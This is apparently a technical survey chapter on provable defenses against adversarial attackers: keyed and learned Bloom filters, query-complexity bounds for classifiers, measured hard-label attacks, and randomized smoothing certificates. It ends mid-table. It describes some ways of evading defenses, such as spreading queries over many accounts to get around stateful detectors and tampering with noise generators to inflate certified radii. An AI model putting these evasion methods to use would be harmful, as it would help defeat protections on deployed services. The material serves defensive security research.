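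A standard Bloom filter has an array of m bits, all 0 at first, and k hash functions that each map an element to a position in the array. Adding an element sets the bits at its k positions to 1. The filter accepts an element if all k of its bits are 1. With n elements stored, the false positive rate is about (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k. For a million elements and a rate ε of 1%, the best choice is about 9.6 million bits (1.2 MB) and seven hash functions. Any filter with that rate needs roughly n log₂(1/ε) bits, or 0.83 MB.

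The 1% rate applies only to elements chosen without regard to the hash functions. If the hash functions are public, an attacker who knows S can build a copy of the filter and try elements outside S on it until one is accepted, which takes about 100 attempts and no queries to the real filter. In *Probabilistic Data Structures in Adversarial Environments*, Clayton, Patton and Shrimpton (2019) reached largely negative conclusions about the usual designs of Bloom filters and two related structures, but showed that simple additions, such as a secret key, make provable error bounds possible with little overhead.

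### A keyed permutation

Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, define security with a game:

1. The attacker chooses a set S of n elements.
2. The defender builds a filter for S, using secret random bits.
3. The attacker submits up to q elements, and each choice may depend on earlier answers.
4. The attacker names one element that is outside S and that it has not yet submitted. It wins if the filter accepts this element.

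The attacker may choose any element, so there is no perturbation budget. There is also no random test example, so the attacker's chance of winning replaces the adversarial risk used for images.

Naor and Yogev's defense works with any Bloom filter. The defender picks a λ-bit key for a pseudorandom permutation, encrypts every member of S before storing it, and encrypts every queried element before looking it up. If the original filter uses m bits and has error rate ε, the keyed filter uses m + λ bits. A polynomial-time attacker who makes any polynomial number of queries wins with probability at most ε plus a negligible function of λ.

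To prove this, Naor and Yogev first replace the permutation with a truly random one. Every new element then goes to a random unused value, whichever element the attacker picks, so choosing cleverly doesn't help and the attacker wins with probability at most ε. If the attacker did noticeably better against the real permutation, running the attack and checking whether it succeeds would distinguish the two. Such a test evaluates the permutation once for each member of S, once for each query and once for the final element. The proof therefore contains a concrete bound:

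Pr[attacker wins] ≤ ε + PRP(t′, n + q + 1).

Here PRP(t′, n + q + 1) is the best advantage in distinguishing the permutation from a random one in time t′ with n + q + 1 evaluations, where t′ is the attacker's time t plus the time to run the filter. The reduction runs the attacker once and loses no success probability.

For AES-128 with n = 10^6 and q = 10^9, the permutation processes about 2^30 blocks. Without its small constants, the formula that Bellare and Rogaway conjectured gives 2^(-55) for an attacker who performs 2^73 operations, plus 2^(-98) for the blocks. The attacker's chance of winning is then at most the ordinary error rate of 1% plus about 3 × 10^(-17), so the error rate determines the result rather than the key length, as with the signature construction.

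A permutation is useful here because it never maps an element outside the set to the same value as a member. A pseudorandom function can produce such collisions, which adds n/u to the error, where u is the number of possible elements. For 128-bit elements, this term is only 3 × 10^(-33). A defender who uses a block cipher as the pseudorandom function must also add the birthday term, which is about 2^(-69) for 128-bit blocks but 2.7% for 64-bit blocks, more than ε.

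The guarantee still holds if the attacker reads the filter's entire memory except the key. Naor and Yogev also implemented the design with the AES instructions built into most modern processors and found it essentially as fast as insecure filters.

### Attackers with unlimited time

An attacker with unlimited time can work out a 128-bit key from the filter's answers, as with the ten-label classifier earlier. This takes around 1,600 answers, compared with 39 for the classifier, because each answer from a filter that accepts 1% of random elements reveals only about 0.08 bits.

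Naor and Yogev's second construction resists such attackers for up to q queries. It uses O(n log(1/ε) + q) bits, so withstanding more queries requires more memory. The filter stores a short random-looking fingerprint of each member in one cell of one of two tables. It accepts an element if the element's fingerprint matches the one in either of its two possible cells.

The fingerprint function has to look random on every element the attacker submits, even if the attacker has unlimited time. This takes at least about one bit of memory per element for each bit of the fingerprint. Naor and Yogev reduce the memory needed by building the fingerprint from separate one-bit functions. Comparing two unrelated fingerprints bit by bit usually reveals a difference after about two bits, so each query uses only a few of the functions. If each comparison starts where the last one ended, the queries are spread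 evenly over the functions, and each function has to look random on only a fraction of the queries.

The proof gives enough detail to estimate the constant hidden by the O notation. The fingerprint has 4 log₂(1/ε) bits, and each one-bit function must look random on 2q/log₂(1/ε) elements. Together, the functions therefore take up at least 8q bits, or 1 GB for a billion queries. If the hidden constant were 1, the whole filter would take 126 MB. The table compares the options for n = 10^6 and q = 10^9.

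| Guarantee | Method | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 1% error, no attacker | Standard filter | 1.2 MB |
| 1% error, attacker with limited time | Keyed permutation | 1.2 MB + 16 bytes |
| At most a 1% chance of even one false positive in all 10^9 queries, attacker with limited time | Keyed permutation with ε = 10^(-11) | 6.6 MB + 16 bytes |
| 1% error, attacker with unlimited time | Fingerprints from one-bit functions | At least 1 GB |
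| No errors, attacker with unlimited time | Exact list of 128-bit elements | 16 MB |

At this query budget, the fingerprint construction is pointless for 128-bit elements. An exact list takes less than a fiftieth of the memory, makes no errors and resists any number of queries, as Naor and Yogev note of exact storage in general. The list's drawback is that it is larger than an ordinary filter. The fingerprint tables alone take about 59 million bits, so the construction uses less memory than the list only up to about 8.6 million queries. With longer elements, the construction would remain useful for somewhat larger budgets.

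Whether a better construction could avoid this overhead is partly open. Naor and Yogev prove that an attacker with unlimited time can defeat any m-bit filter that doesn't change between queries, using on the order of m × 2^(m/n) queries. For the smallest possible filter in the example, this is about 660 million queries times an unstated constant. With about the same memory, their construction provably resists only on the order of 6.6 million queries. If the attacker's queries are all random, it resists n/ε queries, or 100 million.

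The same attack shows that a filter can save memory and resist efficient attackers only if one-way functions exist. The attacker submits random elements, then searches for a set and random bits that would have produced the same answers. A filter built from these agrees with the real one on most elements, so the attacker can use it to look for false positives. The search is the only slow step, and it would be fast if one-way functions did not exist. Garg and colleagues could not prove the corresponding result for classifiers in general.

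### What counts as a win

In Naor and Yogev's game, the attacker must name a new false positive to win. But an attacker who submits q elements to a filter with false positive rate ε can expect to see about qε false positives, or 10 million for a billion queries at a 1% rate. These don't count if the attacker submits them again.

That exclusion suits some applications. After a false positive, a web cache fetches the missing page and stores it, so the same request no longer causes an error. A mail server can block an approved-looking address once someone abuses it. If the operator can't respond in such a way, an attacker can reuse one false positive indefinitely. To prevent this reuse, Bender and colleagues designed filters that adapt after each false positive. *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters* (Tirmazi, 2025) lists as an open problem whether such protection can be combined with the strongest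 guarantee for new elements.

An operator who cares about total damage needs a bound on the number of false positives. In Clayton and colleagues' definition, the attacker wins by finding more than a set number of different false positives during the attack. The probability of winning can then be very small even when ε is large. Suppose each new element has a 1% chance of being accepted, whatever the earlier answers were. An attacker with 1,000 queries expects 10 false positives but has about a 2 in 10 million chance of finding at least 30. Under Naor and Yogev's condition, the bound for the same filter is 1%.

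*Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (Filić, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2022) compares the real filter with an ideal one instead of setting a winning condition. The ideal filter ignores which new element the attacker submits and checks k random positions instead. The attacker can also read the bit array and insert elements during the attack. If no attacker can distinguish the two filters with an advantage above δ, the chance of a false positive is at most p + δ, where p is the rate without an attacker. Part of δ is the advantage against a pseudorandom function, which the paper defines concretely, for a stated running time and number of queries.

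Adaptive insertions can also contribute to δ. An element that the filter has just rejected always sets at least one new bit, so inserting rejected elements fills the array slightly faster than inserting random ones. In a half-full array with seven hash functions, a rejected element sets 3.53 new bits on average, compared with 3.50 for a random one. Filić and colleagues acknowledge that δ is not negligible in the usual cryptographic sense unless the filter becomes much larger, but they consider their bounds useful for choosing parameters. The bounds are slightly worse than the original ones for the condition that Clayton and colleagues use.

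Tirmazi proves that a filter that satisfies this definition with error ε satisfies Naor and Yogev's with error 2ε. The doubling comes from using ε for both p and δ. If p is 1% and δ is 2^(-40), the same argument gives an error of 1% plus 2^(-40), not 2%.

### Letting the attacker pass

In *Bet-or-Pass*, Naor and Oved found a weakness in the original game, which requires the attacker to name an element every time. Their version lets the attacker pass. The attacker gains 1/ε for a correct bet, loses 1/(1 − ε) for a wrong one, and gets nothing for passing. At ε = 1%, the attacker gains 100 or loses about 1.01, so random guessing breaks even on average. The filter is secure if no efficient attacker can expect more than a negligible profit.

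The option to pass helps an attacker when some filters are worse than others. Suppose a defective design has a 0.5% chance of producing a filter that accepts everything, and otherwise produces one with an error rate of 0.5%. An attacker who must always bet wins about 1% of the time, so the design meets the original definition at ε = 1%. An attacker who may pass submits five random elements and bets only if the filter accepts all five. This attacker almost never loses a bet and has an expected profit of about 0.5.

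Naor and Oved explain that this matters for a system with many filters. Among 1,000 servers with this design, about five would accept everything. The attacker could find those five with 5,000 queries and then overload them all at once, even though the average error rate across the servers is still 1%.

The proof for the keyed permutation bounds only the average over all builds, so it doesn't rule out such behavior. Naor and Oved prove that a modified fingerprint filter is secure even if the attacker may pass. The modified filter computes fingerprints with a keyed pseudorandom function, so it no longer needs memory for each query. Each new element gets a random-looking fingerprint, which matches one of two cells with probability at most 2 × 2^(-r) for r-bit fingerprints, regardless of the earlier answers. This is 0.78% for 8-bit fingerprints. With the table sizes from Naor and Yogev's construction,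 a million elements take about 2.2 MB, compared with 1.2 MB for the keyed standard filter.

The proof also gives a concrete bound on the attacker's expected profit. The largest possible gain and the largest possible loss add up to 1/(ε(1 − ε)), or about 101 at ε = 1%. Since the attacker would expect no profit against a truly random function, the expected profit is at most 101 times the advantage against the pseudorandom function. An advantage of 2^(-40) limits the expected profit to about 10^(-10).

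Naor and Oved left open whether a standard Bloom filter is secure in this sense if keyed pseudorandom functions replace its hash functions. Tirmazi claims that it fails "in all practical cases", because every bit in the array might be 1, in which case the filter accepts everything. Tirmazi's theorem shows failure only when ε is below the probability that every bit is 1. With the usual number of hash functions, the paper's lower bound on that probability is 1 − m/2, where m is the number of bits. This is negative for any array of more than two bits, so the bound is vacuous. In a filter with 9.6 million bits, about half are 1, and the chance that all are 1 is practically zero.

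The standard filter can still fail the asymptotic test because the number of 1s varies slightly from one build to the next. In the example, this changes the error rate by about 0.12% of its value. An attacker can estimate the actual rate from many queries and bet only if it is above average. If ε is exactly the average rate, the expected profit is about 0.0005. A longer key doesn't reduce this profit, so it is not negligible in the asymptotic sense, but it is a thousand times smaller than the profit against the defective design. An operator can practically eliminate it by building the filter for a rate of 0.99% and promising 1%, because a rate above 1% would then be about eight standard deviations above the average.

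### Adding a trained model

A learned Bloom filter places a trained model in front of an ordinary filter. The model estimates the probability that an element belongs to S and accepts the element if the estimate reaches a threshold τ. The rest go to the ordinary filter, which serves as a backup and stores the members of S that the model rejects. If members resemble each other, as malicious web addresses often do, the combination can make fewer errors than a standard filter of the same size.

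The model also gives attackers a new target. Elements that it accepts never reach the backup filter, so a key in the backup filter cannot stop them. Reviriego and colleagues showed that an attacker can slightly alter one accepted element to produce more. For example, removing the "s" from "https" can make the model classify a harmless address as malicious.

Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi (2024), in *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters*, fix this by letting the model only sort the elements. They give two constructions:

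- PRP-LBF has two keyed filters of Naor and Yogev's type, each with its own permutation key. One handles elements that score at least τ, and the other handles the rest.
- Cuckoo-LBF sorts elements in the same way but uses two of the keyed fingerprint filters.

In both constructions, even an attacker who knows everything about the model has to find a false positive in one of the keyed filters. The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most the larger of the two filters' error rates plus a negligible term, regardless of the model's accuracy.

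Almashaqbeh and colleagues consider several kinds of attacker. A fully adaptive attacker chooses every query and can also have the defender build filters and train models for other sets. A partially adaptive attacker chooses only a fraction of the queries, and the rest are random. They prove PRP-LBF secure against both. They leave open whether Cuckoo-LBF, which is secure against attackers who may pass, also meets the fully adaptive definition.

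Their main definition fixes n, q and ε and requires that every polynomial-time attacker win with probability at most ε "for all large enough" λ. This says nothing about λ = 128, the key length in their own comparison. A concrete version has to give the key length and the attacker's running time, and include the advantage against the permutations:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ max(ε₁, ε₂) + 2 × PRP(t′, n + q + 1),

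where ε₁ and ε₂ are the error rates of the two keyed filters. This applies to an attacker who knows the model but can't request other builds.

For a fully adaptive attacker, a concrete version also has to specify whether those builds share the secret key. One of the proofs that separate the definitions works only if they do, because its attacker reads the key from such a build. If the builds share both the key and the hash functions, the attacker can defeat a keyed standard filter without querying it. The attacker asks for a filter in which a candidate x replaces one member of S, and compares its bit array with the original. If the new array sets no bits that were unset in the original, x is a false positive. At ε = 1%, finding one takes about 100 builds on average. The security proof treats each array as the encoding of a random set, which is true of one array but doesn't cover comparisons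 between two. Using a new key for every build prevents the attack.

### Memory and error rates

If a learned filter uses m bits, including m_C for its backup filter, PRP-LBF uses m + m_C + 2λ bits. The two keys take 32 bytes at λ = 128, so nearly all the extra memory goes to the second backup filter. Cuckoo-LBF uses the memory for the model plus O(n log(1/ε) + λ) bits, with an unstated constant.

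Almashaqbeh and colleagues compared PRP-LBF with a single keyed filter for 1.7 million web addresses and 2 MB of memory. In PRP-LBF, they gave 1 MB to the model and 0.5 MB to each keyed filter. They assumed that the model produces a quarter as many false positives as a standard filter of the same size. They report that PRP-LBF has the lower error rate as long as the attacker chooses less than half of the queries.

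Their stated formula and parameters don't reproduce that threshold. A single 2 MB filter has about 9.4 bits per address and an error rate of about 1.1%. The two filters in PRP-LBF share only 4.7 bits per address. With the addresses split evenly, each has an error rate of about 10%. If half of the queries are adversarial, those alone add about 5 percentage points to the overall error rate, and more if the split is uneven. By this calculation, even with the most favorable split, PRP-LBF is better only when less than about 3% of queries are adversarial. If the attacker chooses every query, PRP-LBF's error rate is about ten times that of the single filter.

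Almashaqbeh and colleagues also built all four filters and tested them, without an attacker, on about 223,000 malicious and 428,000 harmless addresses. The learned versions usually had lower error rates for the same memory, but the difference disappeared as memory increased. The versions with fingerprint tables skipped any address they could not place after 5,000 attempts. A skipped malicious address can pass as harmless. This is a false negative, which the definition of a Bloom filter rules out, and the reported false positive rates don't include it.

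## Limiting queries without a secret key

Naor and Yogev's fingerprint filter withstands attackers with unlimited time because it stores fresh secret bits for the queries it has to answer. An ordinary trained classifier has no key, but an attacker still doesn't know the random choices made during training or, if the data are private, the training examples. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Gluch and Urbanke (2021) ask how many queries an attacker needs to make up for not knowing these.

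Their attacker knows the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing time. The game has three steps:

1. The defender trains a classifier with two labels on m random examples.
2. The attacker submits up to q inputs, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and sees only the labels.
3. The attacker commits to an attack rule, which specifies a change of length at most b for every possible input.

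Let η be the adversarial risk against an attacker who sees the whole model. The attacker in the game succeeds if its rule fools the classifier on at least a fraction η/2 of inputs. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries q at which some attacker succeeds with probability at least 99%. This standard is demanding for the attacker because η is close to 1 for many undefended networks, so a rule that fools the classifier on 49% of inputs counts as a failure.

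### One bit per query

The general lower bound comes from the same counting as in the earlier example with ten labels. With two labels, q answers can form at most 2^q different sequences, and the attacker has one attack rule ready for each. Let s be the best chance that a single rule, fixed before any query, succeeds against a newly trained classifier. By the union bound, the attacker succeeds with probability at most 2^q × s. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, it therefore needs

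q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

Gluch and Urbanke prove this result, Theorem 1, with an entropy argument. Entropy here measures, in bits, the unpredictability of the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's label changes. If training can produce many boundaries that each require a different attack rule, s is tiny and the attacker has to make many queries to learn which boundary it faces. The randomness of training therefore protects the classifier as a secret key would. The bound covers adaptive queries, unlike the query term for Shi and colleagues' ensemble.

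The theorem also gives a concrete bound on adversarial risk. The attacker fools at least η/2 of the inputs with probability at most 2^q × s, and otherwise fools less than η/2 of them, so its overall chance of winning is at most η/2 + 2^q × s. Reducing s doesn't lower the η/2 term. The theorem also holds for smaller fractions of η than one half, but a lower target is easier for the attacker to reach, so s is larger.

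Training has two weaknesses as a substitute for a key. The first is that the same rule may work against different boundaries. Adversarial examples often transfer between separately trained networks, and s measures this transfer. If one fixed rule works against 10% of the networks that training might produce, the theorem guarantees only that an attacker needs four queries.

The second is that the secret may be small. If the training data are public, as with CIFAR-10, only the random choices remain hidden. If a 32-bit seed determines all of them, an attacker can guess it with probability 2^(-32), so s is at least that large and the theorem cannot guarantee more than 32 queries.

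### Nearest neighbors on two lines

The first worked example is a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. The inputs lie on two parallel lines of length m, a distance z apart, and each line has its own label. The classifier stores about 2m random examples, roughly one per unit of length on each line, and the attacker may move an input by z/10.

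Such a small move usually doesn't change the classification. It can do so only near a stretch of about 1.79z or more without a training example, where an input pushed toward the other line can end up closer to an example on that line. These gaps occur independently along the lines, so finding one doesn't help the attacker find distant ones. By Theorem 2, the attacker needs on the order of m queries. The bound can't be of a higher order, because an attacker can find the gaps by testing points at regular intervals along both lines.

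The theorem does not give a specific number of queries for a chosen m. Its constant depends on z, but the proof does not work out how, and z must exceed an unstated constant. The attacker must also achieve a fraction 1 − λ(z) of the full-knowledge success, where λ(z) is another unspecified function (unrelated to key length). With 50,000 examples per line, the guarantee could be 50,000 queries, five queries or none.

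The choice of learning algorithm matters more than m. If the defender instead separates the two lines with a straight boundary, the attacker can use binary search to locate two points on it to within a thousandth of z. This takes about 20 queries in total, regardless of how many examples the defender used.

Gluch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbor classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions. The number of examples they need there can grow like 2^(d log d), where d is the number of values in an input. A bound of order m would then be enormous, but the classifier would also need an enormous amount of memory.

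### Quadratic networks on two spheres

In the second example, inputs with one label lie on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, and inputs with the other label lie on a sphere of radius 1.3. A quadratic network, which has one hidden layer that squares its values, learns an ellipsoid as its decision boundary. The data look the same from every direction, so training is equally likely to produce any rotation of that ellipsoid, and the rotation it produces is the secret.

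Gluch and Urbanke prove a bound of order d for a simpler model, in which all the errors form one round patch covering 1% of one sphere. The attacker may move inputs by about 2.3/√d, which is enough to push half of that sphere into the patch if the attacker knows where the patch is. The proof shows that a rule that is nearly optimal for one patch can't be nearly optimal for another whose direction is within 1.8 degrees of perpendicular to the first. In high dimensions almost all directions are that close to perpendicular, so any one rule is nearly optimal for only a small share of patches.

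Lemma 1 does not state its constants, but the angles in its proof determine them. The table gives the resulting bound, computed with a normal approximation, for an attacker who wants to succeed with probability at least 1/3.

| Dimension (d) | Share of patches one rule might cover | Queries needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 48% | vacuous |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 picture) | 8% | about 2 |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 pixels in color) | 4 × 10^(-34) | about 110 |

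The bound grows by one query for roughly every 1,400 dimensions, and it applies only to attackers who aim for at least about 99.96% of the success possible with full knowledge. It does not cover an attacker who aims to fool the classifier on 49.9% of the affected sphere when the maximum is 50%.

A matching attack shows that the bound of order d queries is tight for this model. The attacker submits random points from both spheres, averages the ones that the classifier mislabels to estimate the center of the patch, and pushes every input toward it. For real quadratic networks, the lower bound of order d is a conjecture. Gluch and Urbanke expect that an attack using on the order of d² queries exists, since describing an ellipsoid takes on the order of d² numbers (about 125,000 for d = 500).

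### Accuracy as a source of security

Theorem 4 has explicit constants and applies to many learning algorithms. Let δ be the classifier's ordinary error, and suppose that training produces a classifier that mislabels any given point within distance b of the data with probability at most Cδ. Then the query complexity is at least log₂(η/(3Cδ)), so a more accurate classifier is harder to attack.

The logarithm makes this gain small. With an error of 1% and the favorable values η = 1 and C = 1, the bound is six queries. Guaranteeing 128 queries would require an error of about 10^(-39).

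Quadratic networks come closer to such error rates than image classifiers do. Gluch and Urbanke cite an experiment with d = 500 in which a network had an estimated error of 10^(-20), while changes of length 0.18 could fool it on half of all inputs. Setting C = 1 gives 64 queries. But a change of 0.18 can move an input past radius 1.15, where the true label switches. Any such classifier is wrong about half the time on inputs either just inside or just outside that radius. Cδ is then at least about 1/2, and the bound is vacuous.

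The paper's calculation uses b = 0.1 and assumes that C stays constant as δ shrinks. This assumption is also doubtful. If the network's output is roughly normally distributed and its error is 10^(-20) on both spheres, it mislabels about 8% of points at radius 1.1. C is then close to 10^19, so the guarantee covers about two queries at best.

### Linear and exponential costs

Under a linear bound, the input dimension must grow in proportion to the number of queries q. Suppose a service has a million users who may each submit 100 queries, or 10^8 in total. At one query per 1,400 dimensions, withstanding all of them would take inputs with about 140 billion values. If each query against a keyed scheme instead has a 2^(-λ) chance of success, then by the union bound, 27 more bits of key are enough to offset the added risk from all 10^8 queries.

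Gluch and Urbanke also describe a defense that adds randomness to any accurate classifier and at most doubles its error. Its query bound is of order D/(b√d), where D is the distance between the two classes, so b must shrink as the number of queries q grows. For a CIFAR-10 image and 1,000 queries, b can be at most about D/55,000, times an unstated constant.

They write that an efficient general defense with a query complexity exponential in d "would arguably solve the adversarial robustness problem". Theorem 1 can't prove such a result with a secret of practical size, because it assumes that each answer may reveal a full bit, whereas a wrong guess at a password rules out only that password.

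### How many queries attacks use

Measured attacks show how many queries are enough for an attack to succeed, whereas Theorem 1 gives a number that is too few. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the first attack that used only a classifier's labels needed over 100,000 queries for large images, and later attacks cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. An operator who had set a limit of 10,000 queries based on the first attack would have lost that protection when the later ones appeared.

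*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies the harder task of forcing a particular wrong label. The attacker has one picture of the target class and alters it at random. It then shifts every color value in the picture under attack by the same amount, up where the altered picture's value is higher and down where it is lower. A single query tests whether the label changes to the target. Once a set of shifts works, the attacker reverses the shifts for blocks of values to find a smaller change that also works. The table shows the share of attacks that succeed when each color value can change by at most 3% of the full range for CIFAR pictures and 20% for ImageNet.

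| Classifier | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on adversarial examples | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 5.7% |

With ten pictures of the target class instead of one, success on CIFAR-10 at 5,000 queries rises to 91.1%. On ImageNet, 30 pictures raise it to 77.4%. The median successful attack with one picture takes about 1,300 queries on CIFAR-10 and 645 on ImageNet, both well below d. However, these counts are for attacking a single input, while Gluch and Urbanke's attacker has to learn a rule for all inputs. Ordinary robust training (last row) lowers this attack's success far more than any query limit above 500 in the table does.

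An attacker who already has other models can succeed with even fewer queries. In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, and counted any wrong label as a success. Without other models, their attack succeeded on 30.7% of pictures after 10,000 queries. When they used two other image classifiers to find directions to try, it succeeded on 48.7% after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000.

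Large theoretical query counts can overstate how hard a classifier is to attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, prove that random search finds a direction moderately aligned with the best one if it makes enough tries. For a CIFAR-10 image, their formula gives about 1.5 × 10^13 tries for an even chance of finding such a direction. That many tries are sufficient for this crude method, but not every attack needs them. Liu and colleagues note that getting the most important 20–30% of the signs right is enough for success rates above 70%, and they design their attack for budgets that can be below 100 queries.

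### Why a rate limit is not a query budget

In a theorem, q counts all of the attacker's queries, but a service usually limits queries per account, and one attacker can hold many accounts. At 100 queries per account, 50 accounts supply the 5,000 queries in the last column of the table. Even one extra account can make a proven bound vacuous. If s is 2^(-100) and each account gets 60 queries, an attacker with one account succeeds with probability at most 2^(-40), but with two accounts the bound is 2^20.

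Operators can make extra accounts harder to get. *D-ADD* (2025), a defense against copying a model through its answers, examines at most the last 64 queries from each account. The paper estimates that evading it takes thousands of accounts, and notes that providers commonly limit how many each user can open. *ADAGE* (2025), which defends models that work on graphs, suggests having a trusted third party verify identities, or charging users. These measures make attacks harder, but they give a value for q only if the operator can also state how many accounts one attacker could control. A limit on the service's total traffic would bound q regardless of the number of accounts, but an attacker could use it up and shut out everyone else.

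Another approach is to compare each query with past queries from all users and block those that look like steps of an attack. Ali, Azad and colleagues describe the practical difficulties in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. One such detector needs about 95 GB to store 100 queries from each of a million users. Another clears its history every 24 hours, and its designers estimate that an attack would therefore take 333 days on average. Ali and colleagues object that a patient attacker can stop when detected, wait for the history to expire and start again from another account. They also found that adapted attacks could evade several recent detectors. Even a working detector limits only the queries it recognizes as related, so it doesn't enforce a value of q either.

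None of these measures affects an attacker who prepares adversarial examples on its own model and submits only the finished picture. Detectors of this kind were not designed for such transfer attacks, and Ali and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested them against these attacks. Theorem 1 accounts for transfer through s, the chance that a rule prepared without any queries succeeds. At q = 0 the bound 2^q × s equals s, and no limit on queries can lower s.

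## Randomized smoothing: certificates with stated failure rates

Randomized smoothing proves that no adversarial example exists within a certain distance of the input, so unlike a query limit, it covers transfer attacks. The guarantee needs no secret key and no limit on the attacker's time or queries, but it doesn't cover images farther away. It can also fail with a small, stated probability, because the defender estimates how a network responds to random noise from a finite number of samples.

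### From noisy copies to a radius

Lecuyer and colleagues first proposed smoothing as a provable defense. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then proved the largest radius that the method can certify. Smoothing works with any classifier f. The smoothed classifier g outputs the label that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of the input x. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and is added independently to every color value, which ranges from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright).

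Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates them:

1. Run f on a few noisy copies, typically 100, and note the most common label.
2. Run f on n new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Use the count to compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability. The standard method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, gives a bound that is too high with probability at most α.
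4. Abstain if p is 1/2 or less. Otherwise, certify the radius R = σΦ^(-1)(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ^(-1) is its inverse. The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", p is about 0.989 and R is 2.29σ. With σ = 0.25, g assigns the label "cat" to every picture within distance 0.57 of the original.

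To derive the formula, suppose an attacker moves the picture by a distance r, so that the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The defender knows only that f labels at least a share p of the old cloud "cat", so the proof has to assume the f that labels the smallest share of the new cloud "cat". That f gives the label to the points whose density in the old cloud is highest relative to the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of the move. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the move, at a distance σΦ^(-1)(p) from x, and labels everything on the near side "cat".

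After the move, the center of the cloud is r closer to this boundary, so the share of "cat" labels is Φ(Φ^(-1)(p) − r/σ). This is above 1/2 exactly when r is less than σΦ^(-1)(p). No larger radius follows from p alone, because f might be the classifier with the flat boundary.

### The price of radius and confidence

Cohen and colleagues use n = 100,000 and α = 0.001. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the label's true probability may be slightly below 1. A label with probability p is assigned to all n copies with probability p^n, so the best lower bound on p is α^(1/n), or about 0.99993. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 3.81σ in this setting, even for a classifier that gives every picture the same label.

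The table shows how many copies the defender needs for larger radii and smaller failure rates, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Radius | α = 0.001 | α = 2^(-40) | α = 2^(-128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 5,100 | 20,500 | 65,700 |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 875,000 | 2.8 million |
| 5σ | 24 million | 97 million | 310 million |

Increasing the radius takes far more computation than lowering α. Raising the radius from 4σ to 5σ multiplies the computation by 110, whereas lowering α from 0.001 to 2^(-128) multiplies it by only 13. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. At that speed, certifying a radius of 5σ would take more than seven hours. The defender can also increase the radius by raising σ, but the added noise hides more of the picture. Accuracy on unaltered ImageNet pictures fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at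 σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

A failure rate of α = 0.001, or about 2^(-10), is high by cryptographic standards. An attacker with 2^73 operations has only a 2^(-55) chance of finding a 128-bit key. A service that certifies a million pictures at α = 0.001 could expect up to about a thousand false certificates, and the union bound on the chance of at least one reaches 1 after a thousand pictures. With α = 2^(-40), the chance of any false certificate in a million is at most about one in a million. For n = 100,000, this lowers the maximum radius only from 3.81σ to 3.45σ, and α = 2^(-128) lowers it to 3.13σ. Operators could therefore use cryptographic failure rates. Cohen and colleagues also found that α had little effect on the share of pictures they could certify.

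The thousand false certificates are an upper limit. An overestimate of p is usually slight, so it adds only a little to the certified radius, and the certificate is false only if an adversarial example lies within that added distance.

The failure rate α applies to each attempt at certification, not to each certificate issued. Suppose α is 0.001 and only 1% of a million pictures are robust at a given radius. Up to 990 of the others could receive false certificates. If the 10,000 robust pictures all receive valid ones, about 9% of the certificates are wrong.

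### Pictures without a certificate

Certified accuracy at radius b is the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least b. It gives a bound on adversarial risk for an attacker with unlimited time and queries:

AdvRisk(b) ≤ 1 − certified accuracy at b + sampling errors.

Sampling produces a wrong certificate with probability at most α, and the defender's predictions, which also rely on sampling, add at most a similar amount of error. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 49% at b = 0.5, so the bound on adversarial risk is about 51%. Sampling noise contributes only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points of this. The bound is largely determined by the images without a certificate, much as it was by ordinary error in the signature construction.

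Cohen and colleagues also give a formula that corrects measured certified accuracy for false certificates. For their 500 ImageNet test images, a measured accuracy of 49% becomes a lower bound of 48.0% with 99.9% confidence. Generalizing from these images to all similar images adds an uncertainty of about ±4.4 points at 95% confidence, so testing more images would improve the bound more than reducing α.

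### Faulty random numbers

The proof assumes perfect Gaussian noise, but computers generate noise from the output of a random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, studied an attacker who can tamper with that generator. They certified 500 CIFAR-10 images with σ = 0.25, n = 10,000 and α = 0.001, then repeated the process with altered generators that made the noise lopsided or changed how often large values occurred. The table compares the false radius with the original for three of the alterations, covering only images that got the same label both times. The last column gives the result of a standard test for Gaussian noise on 5,000 values, where a small number indicates tampering.

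| Alteration | Radius overstated more than 1.5 times | Largest overstatement | Test result (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly lopsided noise | 28% of pictures | 81 times | 3 × 10^(-44) |
| Slightly lopsided noise | 9% | 18 times | 2 × 10^(-6) |
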